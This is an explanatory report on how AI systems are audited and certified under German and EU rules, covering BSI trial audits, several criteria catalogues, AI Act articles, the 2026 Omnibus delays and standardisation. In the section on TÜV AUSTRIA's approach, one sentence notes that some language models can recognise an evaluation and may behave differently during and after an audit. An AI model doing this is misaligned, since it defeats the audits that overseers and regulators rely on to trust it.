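A second project, AIMobilityAudit, was to run until September 2024 with the same partners, according to B2B Cyber Security. Von Twickel's slides say it aimed to audit more complex systems, including some of industrial grade, test how well current defences work, and write a technical guideline for vehicle approval. No final report has been found, so it is unclear whether the partners audited an industrial system or, if so, whether it passed.

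The guideline exists in some form. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists a BSI technical guideline among the documents for a January 2025 meeting in Geneva, where a United Nations working party discussed AI in vehicles. A companion document, BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), is dated 20 January. It is unclear from the listings whether the guideline was a draft or came out of AIMobilityAudit, though the subject and timing fit. The title suggests that the guideline sets out a procedure for deriving requirements rather than a list of fixed limits. That would make sense after the trial, since each use needs its own threshold, but someone would still have to justify each threshold.

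The BSI has also published catalogues for other fields. The one for finance has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, according to a summary by the consultancy d-fine, *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*. It includes fairness, which neither the matrix nor the car project covered. Von Twickel's slides had classed ethics as not relevant to the BSI. usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* describes a second catalogue, for public administration. heise online's *Data quality* reported that a draft on the quality of training data contains 143 metrics and methods.

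In July 2026 the BSI published a more general draft, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), and invited comments until 31 August. usd's *A5* (2026) explains that the first criteria form a base module for any technology and application. The audit method follows C5, the BSI's catalogue for cloud services, and ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. Starting with a general module reverses the order proposed in the 2021 whitepaper, which was to begin with a few applications and generalise later. A module for every application can hardly include a figure such as 90% accuracy in heavy rain, so auditors would need to get such figures elsewhere.

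### An outside attempt with the Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue

Fraunhofer IAIS, a sister institute of HHI, has its own catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Poretschkin and colleagues. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each area, developers work out the risks of their application and then argue that their safeguards are good enough, much as in the claims, arguments and evidence framework. The catalogue also helps providers of high-risk systems prepare their technical documentation.

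Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried the catalogue on a system they had not built. They chose EmoPy, an open-source program that recognises emotions in faces, and RIOT, a project that used it, because the catalogue requires an AI component within a larger system. EmoPy's code is fairly small, its developers had documented their choice of model, and the AI Act can apply to emotion recognition. They could not use TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue because only a summary of it is public.

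The IAIS catalogue gave the assessment a clear structure, but Autischer and colleagues found it cumbersome and slow to use. The larger obstacle was that nobody maintained EmoPy any more. Its former developers answered questions, but most of the information had to come from existing documents. In a normal certification, the auditor could ask the developer for a missing test or record.

This makes EmoPy a somewhat unfair test of a catalogue that developers are supposed to help fill in. It is still informative about external audits, because the auditors could read all of EmoPy's code but had no development team to explain earlier decisions and produce new evidence. The 2021 whitepaper treated access mainly as a conflict with the developer's intellectual property, but access was a problem here even without that conflict. Many companies build products on open-source models whose original developers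 have moved on, and auditors of those products will have the same difficulty.

### TÜV AUSTRIA's statistical approach

TÜV AUSTRIA has carried out several audits of AI systems in production and revised its catalogue in response. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe the result. The catalogue keeps its three chapters, but the core is now a concept called functional trustworthiness, which has three conditions:

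- The developer defines the application domain precisely in statistical terms.
- Minimum performance requirements follow from the risk.
- The auditor tests these requirements on independent samples from the domain.

The sign classifier's audit result depends on how its domain is defined. Suppose it is right on 99% of signs in dry weather and 78.72% in heavy rain. If 5% of the signs in the domain are in heavy rain, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 78.72%, or about 98%, and it easily passes a 90% threshold. If half are in heavy rain, the same network's accuracy is about 89% and it fails. A developer could therefore get a better result by choosing a convenient domain, so an auditor has to check the definition against the places where customers will use the product. A separate minimum for heavy rain may also be necessary, because a high average doesn't help a driver in those conditions.

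By this standard, the 2022 trial was incomplete. The team assumed a car in Germany but did not define how often each condition occurs, chose the threshold as an illustration, and took its samples from a benchmark with artificial rain. Schweighofer and colleagues report that real developers often make related mistakes: they define domains poorly, let test data leak into training, neglect biases and fail to check for drift. An auditor can find all of these without understanding how the network works internally, which makes the approach practical.

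Testing has limits when the inputs are not a random sample, as in a deliberate attack. It also relies on the system behaving the same way during and after the audit, which is doubtful for language models because some can recognise an evaluation.

The TÜV companies now want to offer such checks on a larger scale. In November 2026 they announced their first joint certification programme for AI, which will start regular operation in 2027. *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* names the three pilot partners: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege. Customers can choose among three modules, and how much evidence they must provide depends on the use and its risk. The announcement cites TÜV's own survey, in which 73% of respondents considered voluntary AI certification important. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) also presented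 a voluntary quality standard, with an online testing portal, for systems below the high-risk threshold.

### Auditing robustness one claim at a time

In 2021, the robustness of a whole system had no clear formal definition. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having auditors assess specific claims. A claim names the system or component, the behaviour it has to maintain, the conditions and the criterion for acceptance. An example is "This classifier stays above 90% accuracy in simulated heavy rain of a stated strength." Evidence for this claim does not show that the classifier stays accurate in fog or under attack. The auditor judges whether the evidence supports the claim and states the scope of the conclusion.

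In the study, published in October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues examined what any method for such audits should provide. They kept 74 of 2,890 records from the literature and derived 43 requirements in 16 categories. They then had 128 practitioners rate every requirement. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.20% expressed agreement or strong agreement. The researchers classed 41 requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported.

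Such broad agreement is encouraging, but it is also to be expected when people rate general principles. Few practitioners would object to documenting the limits of a conclusion. They might disagree much more about whether 79% accuracy in the rain is acceptable, but the survey did not cover such judgements. Since no requirement failed, an audit team with little time can also hardly use the ratings to decide what to leave out.

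The 586 written comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains, which the practitioners did not rate. The 2021 whitepaper had already warned about bought-in data and pre-trained models. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tested whether their requirements improve a real audit.

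## German and EU conformity rules, 2021 to 2026

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its detailed technical requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems, and providers must assess a system against them before putting it on the market. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page mentions software that sorts CVs or scores exams. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, and that law requires a third-party assessment.

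The Act's technical requirements do not apply directly to cars, because vehicle law is in a separate part of its list of product laws. Lawmakers are to write corresponding requirements into the laws in that part "in due course", according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. The Act's assessment routes therefore do not cover the traffic sign classifier from the BSI's trial audit, although vehicle approval rules may eventually require much the same evidence.

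### Which columns became legal duties

Articles 9 to 15 of the final Act contain most of the technical requirements. They match the columns of the Certification Readiness Matrix as follows:

| Matrix column | Article | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 15 | Legal duty, which mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples |
| Safety | (9) | No article of its own, but providers must manage risks to health and safety |
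| Performance | 15 | Legal duty, under the name of accuracy |
| Robustness | 15 | Legal duty |
| Interpretability and explainability | 13, 14 | Partial: users must be able to interpret the output |
| Traceability | 11, 12 | Legal duty to write technical documentation and keep automatic logs |
| Risk management | 9 | Legal duty |
| *Not in the matrix* | 10 | Data governance, including checks for bias |
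| *Not in the matrix* | 14 | Human oversight |

The data row of the matrix covers some of Article 10 apart from bias, because an auditor who scores robustness in the data phase has to ask whether the data represent the conditions of use.

The duty on interpretability is weaker than the whitepaper's interpretability column. A hospital that uses a diagnostic system has to be able to understand what a score of 0.8 means and when not to rely on it, but does not need to know how the network arrived at the score. A provider can therefore probably comply even if nobody can interpret the network's internal workings.

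Some parts of human oversight are easy to audit. An auditor can check that a system has a stop function, or that two people have to confirm a match from remote face recognition before anyone acts on it, as Article 14 generally requires. But testing whether those two people would notice a wrong match requires an experiment with real users.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figures. The 2022 whitepaper had criticised the draft for this kind of generality, which remains in the final text. A law that covers both exam scoring and surgical robots could hardly be more specific, but someone still has to choose the measures and thresholds, and the Act leaves much of that work to standards.

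### Self-assessment and notified bodies

For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone, which the Act calls internal control. A company that sells CV-sorting software checks its quality management system against Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the software as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the software before customers use it, but authorities can investigate afterwards.

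Biometric systems are the only Annex III category that can require a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. A provider of face recognition may choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise it must use a notified body.

Products are assessed under the procedure in their own safety law, and that assessment includes the AI requirements. The Omnibus added a requirement to assess the provider's quality management system. It also narrowed the group of products concerned. AI that only provides convenience or improves efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. In a lift, software that predicts which floor will be busy would normally be exempt, but software that keeps the doors from closing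 on a passenger would count as a safety component.

Under the Act, a notified body can demand the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing and, when other means have failed, examine the trained model and its parameters. Where a notified body is involved, the Act thus largely resolves the conflict between access and intellectual property in the auditor's favour.

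Providers are less certain to get information from their suppliers. The European Parliament and Council require companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access they will give. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. A provider that builds on an abandoned program like EmoPy still has to show that the finished system complies.

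Another amendment concerns security, one of the matrix's weakest columns. A high-risk system that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration under that law covers them. This avoids duplicate checks, but protection against poisoned data or adversarial attacks may then depend on how thoroughly a general product security assessment tests for them.

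### One standard in the Official Journal

A European standard becomes a harmonised standard in the full legal sense when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it is then presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. Providers may use other methods, but they have to justify them.

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission. In May 2023, the Commission asked them to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

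The first resulting standard was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker. The other standards, including those on risk management, data quality and human oversight, were still in development when the European Parliament updated its timeline on 21 October.

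CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard a "fundamental step towards regulatory compliance". The standard explains how an organisation should define, run and maintain a quality management system. The British Standards Institution's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17, which the matrix does not cover. A provider could fully comply with EN 18286 and still lack an agreed way to measure robustness.

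The order in which the standards are arriving fits the 2022 whitepaper's conclusion that auditors were best prepared to check records and processes. It does not strongly confirm that conclusion, because committees can be late for reasons unrelated to science, such as disagreements between members. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had taken up the way the committees work with the Commission.

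### New dates

The 2022 whitepaper had expected the Act to begin to apply within two to three years. The first bans did, in February 2025. The high-risk duties, for which auditors need methods, will come much later:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

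The first group has to comply about five and a half years after the whitepaper, and the second more than six years after it. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III would have applied. The European Parliament and Council justify the delay on the grounds that standards and guidance were late and that national authorities were appointed late.

Without the delay, the duties would have applied before auditors could fully check compliance. But the new dates do not depend on the standards being finished, so the same problem could return in December 2027.

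Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may go on selling the same type and model without a new assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. For a neural network, the exemption may therefore depend on whether retraining counts as a change of design. Retraining a CV sorter every month on new applications, for example, changes its behaviour but not its code. If retraining counts, the exemption will soon lapse for many systems, and providers will have a reason not to correct for drift. If it does not count, a system could come to behave very differently from the one first sold without anyone having to assess it.

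The Omnibus took machinery out of the main regime and moved it to the same part of the list as cars. The Commission must write the AI requirements into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028. By August 2027 it must also specify where other product laws already offer equal protection, so that providers can skip the duplicate requirement. Both changes spare manufacturers some work, but auditors will have to look in more places to find out which requirements apply.

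### Germany's authorities

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, according to a government bill printed by the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber of the German states. Germany was almost a year late. The Bundestag passed the implementing law on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026). The main part of the law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), is an act on market surveillance and innovation known as KI-MIG.

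The law took effect on 29 July. It made the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecommunications, energy and other networks, the market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints office (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Other authorities keep responsibilities in their own fields. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, called this arrangement pragmatic but wanted lean structures and quick cooperation between the authorities.

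The BSI is therefore not the main enforcer of the AI Act in Germany, despite its years of work on audit methods, and seems to have a supporting role. During the legislative process, the Bundestag added a federal and state committee on AI to coordinate the market surveillance authorities (Bundesrat, 2026). The committee includes the authority responsible for the Cyber Resilience Act, which is expected to be the BSI. Because that law is linked to Article 15 of the AI Act, the BSI could then have a substantial say on the security of AI products. It can also influence audits through its criteria catalogues and its work in standards committees.

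### Traces of the whitepapers

The Act resembles the matrix, probably in part because the draft Act influenced the matrix. The Commission published the draft in April 2021, about two weeks before the first whitepaper and a year before the second. The draft already mentioned data poisoning and adversarial examples, and the 2022 paper was written with knowledge of it.

Direct reuse is easiest to show within the BSI. Von Twickel, who co-wrote the whitepaper, cited it in his ENISA slides a year later. This shows that the BSI still found the whitepaper's matrix useful, but not that ENISA or anyone else adopted it.

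Other documents share authors with the whitepapers. Christian Berghoff of the BSI co-wrote the 2021 paper and the later conference paper on the mobility trial. Henrik Junklewitz and Ronan Hamon of the Joint Research Centre co-wrote the 2022 whitepaper and a 2023 Centre report on cybersecurity in the AI Act, which concludes that some AI technologies are not ready for high-risk uses unless other safeguards in the system make up for their weaknesses. The 2021 whitepaper had similarly advised developers to analyse the larger system around a model. The same people may have carried ideas from one text to the next, but they could equally have drawn on research that was well known in the field.

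In other cases, the only link to the whitepapers is similarity. In May 2023, the BSI told the Bundestag's digital committee that suitable test criteria, methods and tools were still lacking (BSI, 2023). It said it was developing them with partners from research and industry and wanted to bring them into the standards to which the draft Act referred. It also recommended combining general standards for all AI with specific ones for each industry. This is close to the whitepapers' programme, and the BSI had helped to write both, but the statement cites neither. The statement is good evidence of what the BSI intended, but it does not show that any of the BSI's test methods ended up in a standard.

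The *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from Germany's two main standards bodies, DIN and DKE, drew on a much broader base of more than 570 experts and identified 116 needs for standards. The first of its six main recommendations is to develop, validate and standardise a general conformity assessment and certification programme for trustworthy AI. This goal matches that of the 2022 whitepaper, which called for audit schemes covering the whole Act. However, the roadmap's summary does not mention the whitepapers, and with so many contributors the idea could have come from many other sources. The roadmap also proposes starting with a programme for all AI, the reverse of the order proposed in the 2021 whitepaper.

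The BSI's A5 draft is modular, like the toolbox proposed in 2021, but its audit method comes from another source, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the toolbox influenced the draft.

### The dispute over independent testing

The TÜV-Verband wants third-party assessment for more high-risk systems, and there is a good argument for it. A provider that assesses its own CV sorter loses sales if the system fails, and a rejected applicant cannot check the result. The association's members have a commercial interest in the proposal, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but not to dismiss it, since providers who prefer internal control also have a financial interest.

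Lawmakers defended self-assessment on practical grounds. In a recital of the 2024 Act, they accepted that third-party assessment is important for complex high-risk systems but limited it outside product law, "at least in an initial phase", because existing certifiers had experience in product safety and the Annex III uses carry different kinds of risk. For example, a TÜV engineer who can test a lift may not know how to test exam-scoring software for unfair results.

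In 2026, the European Parliament and Council put more weight on cost and duplication. They stressed that adding a high-risk AI system to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that even the amended law is too demanding, because the changes are mostly cosmetic and delay the excessive requirements for high-risk systems without correcting them.

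The whitepapers' findings weaken the case for compulsory outside testing in one respect. If no agreed method exists for measuring robustness, a notified body doesn't have one either, and its certificate could give people more certainty than is justified. But people easily overlook mistakes such as leaked test data in their own work. Schweighofer and colleagues often found such mistakes, and an outsider can catch them with existing methods. That is a fairly strong argument for independent checks of data and test design, even while the problems in the harder columns of the matrix remain unsolved.

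The Omnibus also addresses the concern about inexperienced certifiers. Notified bodies will receive codes showing which products, biometric systems and AI technologies they are competent to assess. Established testing companies gain an early advantage, because bodies already designated under a product law may assess the AI in the products it covers for the time being, if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

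For some products, the missing standards will determine who does the testing. Toy law, for example, lets a manufacturer assess a toy itself if it has followed harmonised standards for all the relevant safety requirements. When a high-risk AI system controls the brakes of a ride-on toy, the amended AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every requirement in the Act's technical section. EN 18286 does not cover them all. If nothing more is available by August 2028, the manufacturer will need a notified body. Once the standards are complete, it can go back to assessing the toy itself, and the testing companies will lose the work.
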